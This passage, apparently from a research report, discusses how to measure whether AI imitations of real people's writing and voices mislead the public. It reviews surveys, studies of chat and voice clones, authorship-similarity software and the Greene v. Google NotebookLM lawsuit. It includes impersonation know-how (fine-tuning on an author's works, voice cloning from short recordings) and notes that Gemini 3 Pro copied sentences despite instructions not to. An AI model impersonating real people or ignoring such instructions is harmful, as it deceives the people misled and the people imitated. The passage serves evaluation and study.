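Specialists also disagree about how high the net figure should be today. The chapter on confusion surveys in Diamond and Swann suggests that less than 10% may be enough in an Eveready survey, since people have to think of the brand themselves, but that a Squirt survey may need more than 10%. Tushnet would probably want surveys in general to show more confusion, because they are artificial. People who click on an advertisement are interested enough to look at the seller, whereas survey respondents usually just look at what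 the researcher shows them.

### Why a court's threshold is not a safety limit

Even if courts agreed on a threshold, a developer could not use it to decide how much confusion is acceptable. Judges treat the percentage as one piece of evidence when deciding whether one business should have a remedy against another. They weigh it with the similarity of the marks and other factors, so one claimant may win with 8% confusion and another may lose with 12%.

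Courts can also ignore how much harm the confusion does. The Beefeater trial judge looked for proof that the public's response to the sign hurt the gin maker economically. Markey held that this was an error, because once a survey shows confusion, the law presumes damage. That rule makes sense for protecting a company's control over its reputation, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a misleading column about a library is as serious as a misleading message from someone's bank.

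A limit also affects people who are not confused. If a court bans a restaurant's name because 15% of the public misunderstand it, the other 85% lose a name that some of them may have found funny or useful. Likewise, a developer that blocked every imitation with confusion above 15% would take away parodies that most readers understood.

A developer that had adopted a 15% limit could not tell from the library example's surveys whether it had met that limit, because both intervals include 15 (11.4 to 24.6 for the single column and 9.4 to 26.6 for the chatbot). It would have to decide in advance whether to act when the estimate passes the limit or only when the whole interval does.

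### Large audiences and rare disasters

If 600 neighbours read the library column, net confusion of 18 points means it misled about 108 of them. Among five million podcast listeners, one point of net confusion would mean 50,000 people misled. A developer that looked only at percentages would worry about the column and overlook the much larger number of people the podcast misled.

The percentage also depends on whom the evaluator counts as the audience. If 10,000 people visited the neighbourhood website that week and most scrolled past the column, the same 108 people are 18% of the column's readers but only about 1% of the site's visitors. A similar choice affected the Lens.com case, where the court treated the number of clicks on the advertisements as the maximum number of people who could have been confused. Clicks were a tiny fraction of the times the advertisements had appeared, but Tushnet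 points out that click rates are always low.

A rare mistake can also be costly. Suppose 4,000 people receive a message in a cloned voice that asks them to send money to a relative, and only one in 200 believes it. If those 20 people lose $3,000 each, the total is $60,000. The 108 neighbours lose no money, but they are misled about what their columnist thinks of the library, and she may lose some of their respect. The survey would probably miss the cloned voice, which is the more harmful imitation. At a rate of one in 200, there is a 22% chance that nobody in a test group of 300 would believe the message, and even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

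Asking respondents whether they would send the money is a poor way to judge severity. Diamond and colleagues warn that people predict their own behaviour badly in situations far from their experience. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as complaints, reported losses and the amounts lost to similar frauds. She can then multiply the rate by the number of people exposed and the typical loss, and present that total alongside the percentage. She should describe in words any harms that have no obvious price, such as a reputation for changing sides.

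### Prompts and later versions

The result of a survey of 20 columns also depends on the prompts used to generate the columns. Suppose that net confusion is 18 points for unsigned columns about local affairs, but 2 points for everything else people request in the columnist's style, such as birthday poems. If local columns make up a tenth of real requests, the average over all requests is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 points. Both figures are correct, but a developer could quote 3.6 to reassure people, or a critic 18 to alarm them. The evaluator should report net confusion separately for each type of request and say how common each type is.

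Users also choose which outputs to publish. If the man had asked for five columns and posted the most convincing, it would probably have misled more people than an average one. With a correlation of 0.05, the best of five would on average lead about 44% of readers to name the columnist, compared with 32% for a column chosen at random. This assumes he can tell which is best, but a man who has followed her work for years may well be able to.

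The meaning of the figure also depends on whether a developer counts prompts or outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of those prompts, about half of the sampled responses were this harmful. Readers of the documentation can't work out what share of all responses were harmful, which is what matters to the people who receive them. Similarly, "4 of 20 prompts produced a misleading column" might mean that nearly every column from those four prompts misled people, or that only one in fifty did.

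The result applies only to the version of the chatbot that wrote the columns. The developer may update the model or change its hidden instructions a week after the survey ends. Repeating the survey after each update would help, but only if the survey is large enough to detect a change. If a second survey of the same size found net confusion of 26 points, up from 18, the interval for the 8-point increase would be roughly −4 to 20, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Using the same prompts both times would make real changes easier to detect.

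### The circularity objection

Another problem with approval beliefs is that neighbours rarely know whether a columnist has agreed to anything, so they infer it from what they think usually happens. A larger sample would not solve this. Vanna White's case depended on this kind of inference, since readers knew that advertisers normally pay celebrities. Diamond and Swann include the argument that consumers know that using someone else's property generally requires permission, and answer survey questions with that in mind.

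But what usually happens depends partly on the law. If courts forbid unlicensed imitations because the public assumes consent, companies will buy licences. The public will hear about the licences and become more likely to assume consent, so the next unlicensed imitation will mislead more people. The courts would then be relying on a belief their own rulings helped to create.

Net confusion can change even when the imitation doesn't, because it depends partly on what readers assume about consent. Suppose an evaluator tests the same library column every year, and the columnist never agrees to it. In the first year, the belief that the columnist approved it accounts for 11 points of net confusion. If newspapers then announce a series of deals with AI companies, that figure might rise to 20. If unlicensed imitations instead become so common that nobody assumes consent, it might fall to 2. A developer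 with a limit of 10 points would have to block the column in the first case but could allow it in the second, perhaps because the developer had itself helped make unlicensed imitations common.

Labels could similarly affect beliefs about authorship. If the law required a label on AI writing and most websites complied, readers would reasonably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled column. The few unlabelled imitations would then mislead more people than they do now.

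Despite this objection, the survey is still useful because it records how many people hold the mistaken belief in a given year. The evaluator can repeat it with new respondents but the same column, control and questions to see whether the figure changes. She can also ask at the end how often people think writers agree to AI imitations, and check whether this belief and the mistaken one rise and fall together. To test the connection more directly, she could recruit a separate sample, tell half of them beforehand that such agreements are common and the other half that they are rare, and compare their approval beliefs. Afterwards, she would have to correct whichever statement was false.

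These surveys would show how much false beliefs depend on current practice, but not which practice people are entitled to expect. In the city where nobody assumes consent any longer, almost no one is wrong about whether the columnist approved the column, but she can still object that the man never asked for her consent.

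## What readers and listeners believe about AI imitations

The percentages in the library example are invented, but researchers have asked people to judge AI imitations of real individuals. Few of these experiments resemble a confusion survey. In most, researchers either warned participants that some of the material was fake or asked them which of two texts was closer to an author's style. Neither approach shows how many readers would form a false belief on their own.

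### Picking out the real philosopher

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an early test of whether people could tell answers by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who died in 2024, from an AI model's imitations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on his works. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and kept the model's first four answers to each. Their 425 participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, and the 302 readers of philosophy blogs 48%. The 98 ordinary participants, most of whom had probably never read him, did little better than chance.

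The experts chose the wrong answer about half the time, but this doesn't measure how often the model misled them, because they had to choose an answer even if they had no idea which was Dennett's. They also knew that a machine had written four of the five. Suppose each expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, with a one in five chance of being right. To score 51%, they would have to recognise it about 39% of the time. The other 61% of their choices would be guesses, so even the wrong ones wouldn't show a firm belief that Dennett had written the answer.

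The line-up also made the task easier by letting the experts compare the imitations with Dennett's real answer, which someone who comes across a single imitation online can't do. But it made the task harder by giving the model four attempts at each question. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

### Clones that chat with friends

An impostor would most like to fool the people who know the target well, who are also the hardest to fool. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) built chat clones of 12 people from their own messages and recruited 114 participants who knew them. Each participant held several three-minute text conversations, some with the real person and some with a clone, and after each one rated the other party on a seven-point scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human".

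The most successful clone was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the person's messages and given a memory of past events. Participants took it for the person in 44% of conversations. The best clone made by prompting alone used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed as the person in 25%, while one based on GPT-4o did so in only 5%. Participants accepted the real people as genuine in 71%.

That last figure shows how much a warning can affect the answers. Participants knew they might be talking to a machine, and they decided they were in 29% of their conversations with someone they actually knew. The clone's 44% should therefore be compared with the 71% for real acquaintances, not with 100%. Someone who receives an unexpected message from a friend has no such warning and might be easier to fool. The researchers also revealed the truth after every conversation, which gave participants practice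 that ordinary people don't get.

In one respect, this experiment comes close to measuring who participants believed wrote the messages. The only possibilities were the friend or an AI, so a participant who answered "human" was saying that the friend wrote them. But Shi and colleagues had no control group chatting with a clone of somebody else, so nobody can calculate net confusion from their results.

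The best clone seemed more human in conversations about personal matters, such as a favourite holiday, than in those about general ones, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Its average rating was 4.17 for personal topics and 3.19 for general ones. Real people were also rated higher on personal topics, at 5.05 compared with 4.39, so part of the difference probably comes from the topics themselves. The clone's ratings therefore don't establish that personal facts are more convincing than style.

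A successor study, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026), returned to the format of Alan Turing's original test, in which a judge converses with two hidden players and must say which is which. Its system imitated one of the paper's authors by searching ten years of that author's private messages and adding relevant ones to a language model's prompt. The judges were 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. When the system played against the author, they correctly picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it played against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

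Neither result differs significantly from chance, but the experiment was much too small to establish that the friends couldn't tell the author from the machine. The system fooled the judge in 7 of the 20 rounds against the author, or 35%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 57%. Wellyanto and colleagues treat their figures as suggestive and present the game as their main contribution.

In the rounds against a friend, the author was absent and both players were impostors, so any choice was wrong. The result suggests that the machine may have been the better impersonator, but it can't show that anyone would have been fooled if they had been allowed to answer "neither".

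Wellyanto and colleagues also summarise a related experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which people ranked possible replies by how plausibly each came from a particular volunteer. The imitations did far better with strangers than with the volunteer's acquaintances. Testing a clone only on strangers would therefore overstate how convincing it is to people who know the person.

### Public figures on *Question Time*

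A British study of public figures told participants about AI only at the end, unlike the experiments with Dennett's answers and chat clones. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians, journalists and other well-known people answer audience questions. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the opening paragraph of each speaker's Wikipedia article and told it to answer the same question as that person, in about 200 words. Then 948 British adults, who believed that all the answers came from the programme, read real and imitated ones. Each answer appeared with the speaker's name, and participants rated how likely it was that the speaker had really given it.

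On average, people rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The gap was 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, when they saw one answer at a time, and 0.22 when they saw the real and imitated answers side by side.

One group of participants saw a short biography with each answer. As a control, the researchers put another speaker's name and biography on some of the real answers this group saw. Participants rated these misattributed answers 0.46 standard deviations below correctly attributed ones and 0.71 below the imitations, so they weren't simply believing anything that appeared under a famous name.

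However, the control doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo captured anyone's manner. The real speakers answered on television without time to prepare, and participants found the imitations much more coherent and relevant. They may have assumed that a tidy answer was more likely to be genuine. The biography shown to participants was also the paragraph the model had worked from, so an imitation would naturally fit it, although the gap was larger among people who saw only the name. A better control would have been an answer GPT-4 Turbo wrote for a different politician from the same party. If participants had rated that answer just as highly, the evaluator would know that the party line had convinced them and the personal style had added nothing.

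The most worrying result is that differences in content between the imitations and the real answers had little effect on how authentic the imitations seemed. Participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content and only about a third to be similar. A viewer could therefore be misled about a politician's opinions as well as about who wrote the words.

Every answer carried a name, so nobody had to recognise a speaker. That makes the experiment a better guide to the library column with the columnist's byline than to the unsigned one. The results are average ratings, so they don't show what percentage of people believed a speaker had given an invented answer.

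### Closer to the author than a human imitator

The results for GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo are mostly of historical interest because the models are old. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested newer models on fiction, using fine-tuning as well as prompting. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and the same 20 sample excerpts. For 30 of the authors, all living, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

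Readers then compared a human imitation with an AI imitation without knowing which was which. They judged either which was better written or, with a genuine excerpt for reference, which better captured the author's style. The readers were the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 people with college degrees.

The published results are mostly odds ratios, which are easy to misread. MFA readers favoured the fine-tuned model's style with an odds ratio of 8.16, which means they picked the AI passage 74% of the time. That is a preference of about three to one, not eight to one, because the odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. The percentages below are converted from the other odds ratios in the same way.

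| Share choosing the AI passage | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Prompted model, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, better written | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuning made a large difference, at a median cost of $81 per author. A developer that can survey only a few imitations should probably start with those from fine-tuned models. But the 80% of general readers who found the AI passage closer to an author's style were comparing it with a graduate student's imitation. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't compare it with the author's own work or ask whether anyone would have taken it for that work.

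The design is a little like a Squirt survey because it shows readers a genuine excerpt, but they had to choose one passage even if they thought neither sounded anything like the author.

The general readers also disagreed with one another about style. For the prompted models, the kappa for agreement among general readers was only 0.10, compared with 0.58 among MFA readers. If general readers can't agree on which passage resembles an author with a sample of the author's work in front of them, many would probably not recognise an unsigned imitation from memory.

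Newer models may well do better than those in the experiment. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, but they used software to judge the results.

### Recognising a voice and recognising a machine

Researchers who test voice clones usually ask listeners either whose voice they hear or whether it is human. A listener can be right about one and wrong about the other. Someone who hears a clone of the actor Paul Lehrman's voice on a podcast may believe that Lehrman is speaking. Another listener may take the voice for a human narrator she doesn't know, and a third may realise that it is artificial without recognising whose voice it copies.

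Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked separate groups the two questions. They used ElevenLabs software to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each person. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial.

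| What the pair contained | How often the median listener said "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83.3% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |
| A real recording and a clone of somebody else | 3.6% |

The bottom two rows work as controls, showing that listeners didn't just say "same" about every pair or every synthetic voice. Subtracting one median from another doesn't give a proper net figure, but a gap of more than 70 points leaves little doubt that the clones sounded like their originals.

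In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard one recording at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, so they mistook about 39% of the clones for real people. Both experiments drew clones from the same set, so an evaluator could report that the clones "fooled" listeners 83% or 39% of the time, depending on the question listeners were asked.

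Listeners judged more accurately whether a voice was real when the recordings were longer. When they compared two voices, they also answered "same person" more often for longer recordings, even though some of the pairs included a clone. Hearing more of a clone may therefore make listeners more certain whose voice it is, but also more likely to notice that a machine produced it.

The matching experiment resembles a Squirt survey. The listeners didn't know the speakers, so, as in the school secretary's case, their answers mostly show how similar the recordings sounded.

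In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked listeners only whether each voice was human. They also made their clones with ElevenLabs, but used about four minutes of recordings from each speaker. Fifty British listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%.

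These percentages depend heavily on what else people hear. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called 62% of real recordings human when they were mixed with clones, but 81% when the same recordings were mixed with less natural artificial voices that weren't copies of anyone. The clones had apparently made people doubt real speech. A developer could therefore make its clones look more or less convincing by changing the other recordings in the test. The researchers also removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the real speakers sound less human than usual.

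Listeners did not have to identify whose voice had been cloned, and hardly any would have known. A voice with no identifiable owner can sound as human as a clone of Lehrman's, but nobody could wrongly attribute it to its original speaker.

Studies of political speeches come closer to testing whether people can tell who said what, because voters know the speakers. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 2,215 participants tried to distinguish real speeches from fabricated ones. Participants found the same fake videos harder to detect with synthetic speech than with a voice actor's impression. An agency like Young & Rubicam, which hired Midler's former backing singer to imitate her, might therefore mislead more people today by using software.

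Practice doesn't seem to help listeners much in telling artificial voices from real ones. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, reported that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but did not make them any more accurate.

### When readers are told who wrote it

The name on a text can change what readers think of the writing. Haverals and Martin (2026) measured this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the versions from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own from a plain account of the story. Then 556 people compared Queneau's version with GPT-4's and chose the one that better fitted the intended style, such as Cockney or a dream.

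Participants who saw no author's name chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. Those who saw correct labels chose it 47.8% of the time, and those who saw the labels reversed, so that GPT-4's text appeared to be Queneau's, chose it 61.5% of the time. All three groups read the same texts, so the labels alone caused the difference of 13.7 percentage points between the correct-label and reversed-label groups.

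Some of this effect may come from Queneau's reputation rather than from a preference for human writing. The label on the human version named him and his translator, while the other label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with more neutral labels, such as "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only with AI models as judges. Those models showed a stronger bias than people had in the main experiment. They chose GPT-4's text 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% of the time when the labels were reversed.

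If neighbours see the columnist's byline before rating how much the library column reads like her work, the byline will probably raise their ratings. An evaluator should therefore measure resemblance on a copy without the name. An evaluator who also wants to know whether people enjoyed the column should ask them after they have said who they think wrote it.

Readers' preference for a text doesn't show who they think wrote it. In the group that saw no names, more than half of the choices favoured GPT-4's text. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages. A neighbour might prefer the library column to the columnist's recent work and still be certain that she didn't write it.

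People can also mistake AI writing for human writing without attributing it to the person it imitates. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of conversations when it was playing an invented character. Those judges were wrong about the machine, but they weren't attributing its words to any particular person. Similarly, a neighbour who thinks a human wrote the library column may assume that the author was the man who posted it. The neighbour would be wrong about who wrote the column but would not be attributing it to the columnist.

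Haverals and Martin gave readers a false belief about authorship by reversing the labels, then measured how it affected their choices. Their experiment did not measure whether readers form such false beliefs on their own.

### Approval remains untested

None of these studies asked whether people thought the imitated person had approved, licensed or taken part in the imitation. None showed readers an unsigned imitation of a living writer and asked who had written it without mentioning AI or suggesting a name. None played listeners a cloned voice of someone they already knew and asked an open question about who was speaking. The library column therefore needs its own survey on both authorship and approval, because these studies provide no published figure that an evaluator could use instead.

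| Study | What people had to judge | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* | Which of five answers was Dennett's | Identification |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Which of two chat partners was the author | Identification |
| Barrington and colleagues, voice pairs | Whether one person spoke in both recordings | Identification |
| Barrington and colleagues, single voices | Whether a voice was real or AI-generated | Human or AI |
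| Lavan and colleagues | Whether a voice was human or AI-generated | Human or AI |
| *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* | Whether a voice was human or AI-generated | Human or AI |
| Groh and colleagues | Whether a political speech was real or fabricated | Mainly human or AI |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Which passage was closer in style, or better written | Preference |
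| Haverals and Martin | Which passage better fitted a style | Preference |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether a chat partner was a known person or an AI | Human or AI, and authorship belief after a warning about AI |
| Herbold and colleagues | How likely it was that a named speaker gave an answer | Authorship belief, with the name supplied |
| None of the above | Whether the imitated person had agreed to the imitation | Approval belief |

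## Whether similarity software can replace respondents

A similarity score compares two texts or two recordings and doesn't measure what anyone believes about them. Forensic linguists already use programs that estimate whether two texts share an author, and audio companies sell similar tools for voices. A developer with thousands of imitations to assess would save a lot of money if software could predict what readers and listeners will believe. The developer could also ask a language model to answer the survey in place of people.

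### From a text to a distance

Authorship software turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers describing how it is written. Suppose a very crude program counted only contractions and semicolons. The columnist uses 8 contractions and 6 semicolons per thousand words, so her vector is (8, 6). The imitation has 10 contractions and no semicolons, so its vector is (10, 0). The usual measure of how far apart they are is cosine distance:

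cosine distance = 1 − (8 × 10 + 6 × 0) / (√(8² + 6²) × √(10² + 0²)) = 1 − 80/100 = 0.2

A distance of 0 means the two texts use the features in the same proportions. Real programs use hundreds of numbers, most of which don't correspond to any habit a reader could name. Developers train these programs on texts by known authors until two texts by the same person are usually closer together than texts by different people.

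The evaluator needs a threshold distance to judge whether two texts are by the same person. Gupta and Ishihara set theirs using Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each. They took two reviews by each of 2,144 reviewers, made an equal number of pairs by different reviewers, and repeated this ten times. The average distance was 0.197 for reviews by the same person and 0.371 for reviews by different people. A threshold of 0.2648 best separated the two groups.

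The groups overlap because some people write differently from one review to the next. If the distances in each group roughly follow a bell curve, the threshold misclassifies about one human pair in ten. The 0.2648 threshold is also specific to one program and one kind of text, so an evaluator could not simply apply it to newspaper columns. On the same reviews, the five other programs that Gupta and Ishihara tried had thresholds from 0.12 to 0.40.

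### Six models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style and asked six language models to imitate them. They gave each model three of a reviewer's reviews and asked it to write a new one about a different type of product. In a simple prompt, they told the model to learn the reviewer's style. In a more complex prompt, they told it to pay attention to sentence rhythm, vocabulary, detail and tone, and not to copy sentences or phrases. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the reviewer's work was below 0.2648.

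| Source of the text | Average distance, simple prompt | Success rate, simple / complex prompt | Sentences copied exactly, simple / complex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 29% / 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 2% / 3% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 3% / 0% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.448 | 0% / 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0% / 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0% / 0% | 34 / 47 |
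| The reviewers themselves | 0.131 | Not applicable | 58 |

Under the simple prompt, every model except Gemini 3 Pro produced imitations that were, on average, further from their target than a stranger's review typically is. The test was also fairly generous. An imitation at a distance of 0.25 counted as a success, although the chosen reviewers' own texts were only 0.131 apart on average. Consistent reviewers were also easier to imitate, so the success rates would probably have been lower for reviewers picked at random.

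Gupta and Ishihara used models from around the beginning of 2026, and newer ones may do better. They also used prompting alone, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues had found that fine-tuning greatly changed how readers judged style.

### When the leader copies

Gemini 3 Pro's lead depended largely on copying. Gupta and Ishihara compared each imitation with the reviews the model had received. As a baseline, they compared three of each reviewer's own reviews with the other three. The reviewers repeated 58 sentences exactly. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 743 with the simple prompt and 690 when told not to copy, even though the human baseline involved more pairs of reviews.

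They also measured partial copying by counting three-word sequences. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and an imitation contained "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The original has seven three-word sequences and the imitation has eight. They share five of the ten distinct sequences, so their overlap (the Jaccard score) is 0.5. Each reviewer's highest score averaged about 0.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.33 for the human baseline.

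Copying lowers the distance because copied sentences contain the author's habits. As a rough illustration, suppose a model's own writing is at a distance of 0.45 from the columnist's, and the vector for a mixed text is the weighted average of the vectors for its parts. If the model copies a quarter of the text from her columns, the distance falls to about 0.27. If it copies a third, the distance falls to about 0.22 and the text passes the threshold, although the model's own sentences are no more like hers than before.

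A low distance could therefore mean that a model has learned to write like the columnist or that it has copied her sentences. Gupta and Ishihara recommend checking for overlap whenever someone uses a similarity score to evaluate imitation. The difference also affects what counts as a mistake in a confusion survey, because a neighbour who recognises a sentence from a column he has read and says the columnist wrote it is right about that sentence.

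### Journalists, emailers and bloggers

An earlier study, *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025), shows how a high score can arise without any imitation. The researchers tested six models on 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and asked it to write the text described. A verification program then compared the result with the person's real version and classified the two as written by the same author or by different authors.

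Wang and colleagues also ran four of the models with only the summary and no writing samples, so these models could not have learned the author's style from the prompt. The table averages the results for those four models, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Type of text | Classified as same author, with samples | Classified as same author, without samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
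| News articles | 96% | 94% | 3 points |
| Emails | 96% | 85% | 11 points |
| Reddit posts | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Blogs | 19% | 9% | 10 points |

The version without samples works like a survey's control. On the first column alone, the models seem to be very good at imitating journalists and very bad at imitating bloggers. Subtracting the scores for the version without samples shows that the samples helped least with news. The program was probably responding to subject matter, since the journalists in this collection tended to cover different topics. An evaluator who scored the library column would face the same problem if the program treated any article about the bus company as the columnist's.

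Wang and colleagues also ran the texts through GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI writing. It classified fewer than 0.1% of GPT-4o's news articles as human, although the verification program had matched 95% of them to the journalist. A developer could therefore report either that GPT-4o's articles almost always passed as the journalist's or that they were almost always recognisable as AI, depending on which program it used. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero may be better at detecting text from OpenAI's models than from others, since it classified 31% of the news articles by Gemma, a Google model, as human.

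Giving the models ten samples rather than two made little difference to the scores. Wang and colleagues did no large-scale human evaluation, so the scores don't show whether readers would have noticed a difference.

### What software detects and readers miss

An imitation can fail the software's test and still fool people. Gupta and Ishihara say this of their own results, since people may not look closely at style in everyday communication. In Herbold and colleagues' experiment with *Question Time*, British adults rated invented answers as more authentic than real ones, although the invented ones were much tidier than the speakers' actual speech.

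Software can also pick up traces that have nothing to do with the person being imitated. Gupta and Ishihara trained simple word-counting programs to sort texts into seven groups, one for each model and one for humans, and the programs were correct about 87% of the time. The most useful features included "it's", "I've" and "don't". Several of these contractions appear twice in the list of top features, perhaps because some texts used straight apostrophes and others curly ones. If so, the programs partly relied on a detail that hardly any reader would notice and that a website might change automatically when someone posted the text.

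The opposite error is also possible, because readers may recognise a famous writer's style from one or two features that barely affect the score. The remark overheard in a queue takes up perhaps 20 of the library column's 700 words, so it has little effect on a program that summarises the whole text, but it may be a regular reader's strongest clue that the columnist wrote the piece. A parody might exaggerate her short opening sentences so much that the program rates it as less similar to her real columns than another journalist's work, even though her readers recognise the style at once.

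Similarity software also doesn't measure whether readers know the imitated person's work, and they can be misled about that person only if they do. Gupta and Ishihara tested whether reviewers with more distinctive styles were easier to imitate, and found no reliable relationship for any model. Consistency predicted success for five of the six models. The software can therefore rate a reviewer with a plain but steady style as easy to imitate, even though no reader could identify him.

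Neither Gupta and Ishihara nor Wang and colleagues tested people and software on the same imitations, so their experiments can't show how often these two errors occur.

### A radio host and a default voice

The same problem arises with voices, as in a lawsuit against Google. David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In September 2024 Google added a feature to its NotebookLM software that turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two AI hosts, one male and one female. Greene believes that the male host has his voice, and he sued Google in a California court in January 2026.

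Boies Schiller Flexner's *Complaint* (2026), filed for Greene, says that he learned about the voice from prominent journalists and from people who had tried Spotify's year-end AI podcast, which used the same hosts. It alleges that Google deliberately made the host sound so much like him that "ordinary listeners reasonably believed the voice to be Mr. Greene's". It concedes that Google never said the host was Greene.

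The published reactions quoted in the complaint are weaker than that allegation. A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, had used NotebookLM on his own interviews and reported that one voice "sounded eerily like" Greene. He called it "the David Greene imposter", so he plainly did not believe Greene was speaking. A reviewer from a travel technology site compared the conversation to a "typical NPR explainer" and did not mention Greene in the quoted passage. The first reaction shows that someone recognised a likeness, and the second may show only that the hosts sounded like public radio.

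Greene also hired a forensic software company, which compared the AI voice with recordings from *Morning Edition* and his later programme, *Left, Right & Center*. The company reported a confidence rating of 53–60% that Google had trained the software on his voice. Its scale runs from −100% to 100%, so the rating is not a probability slightly better than chance. The company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

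As a check, the company compared the AI host with other NPR presenters and found little or no similarity, which suggests that the tool was not just detecting a public radio style. However, those presenters may sound nothing like Greene. A better control would include many men similar to Greene in age, accent and pitch, to find out how often the tool rates an unrelated speaker above 53%.

Even if only one man in 10,000 reached that rating by chance, about 10,000 in a population of 100 million men would reach it. Most of them have never recorded enough speech to interest a software developer, which leaves fewer plausible candidates, but the rating can't distinguish Greene from someone who happens to sound like him.

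According to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, Google spokesperson José Castañeda denied the allegation and said the male voice is based on a professional actor the company paid. If that is true, the actor may naturally sound like Greene, or he may have been asked to, as Ford's agency asked Midler's former backing singer to sound like Midler. A tool that compares the finished voice with Greene's can't show which is the case.

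### From federal court back to California

Greene brought four claims under California law, including two for violating his right of publicity, and none under the Lanham Act. In March 2026 Google moved the case to federal court. It argued that Greene's claims were really about the copying of his radio and podcast recordings and so fell under federal copyright law.

Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back to the state court on 23 July. He explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that the claims concern what NotebookLM produces, regardless of which recordings Google used to build it. He relied on Midler's case, in which the agency had licensed the song but not the singer's voice. Google replied that a human had imitated Midler. Breyer saw no reason why that should matter and called Greene's claims "just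 like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

Breyer did not rule on Google's separate request to dismiss the claims. Back in the state court, Google filed a demurrer, an objection that the alleged facts, even if true, would not support a valid claim. Coats reported on 29 October that the judge had overruled it, so Google has to answer the claims. The decision does not establish where the voice came from or what anyone believed on hearing it.

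### Three separate questions about a voice

The forensic company's rating measured similarity, but the complaint uses it as evidence about training. An evaluator should treat similarity and training as separate questions from what listeners believe.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Evidence in Greene's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train the software on his voice? | Training records, contracts and recordings of the actor | An inference from similarity and from the recordings available to Google |
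| How closely does the AI voice resemble his? | Speaker comparison software with suitable controls, or listeners comparing recordings | A rating of 53–60%, and little similarity to other NPR hosts |
| Do listeners believe that he is speaking or has agreed to the use of his voice? | Open questions to people who hear the podcast, with a control voice | An allegation of confusion, and published remarks about likeness |

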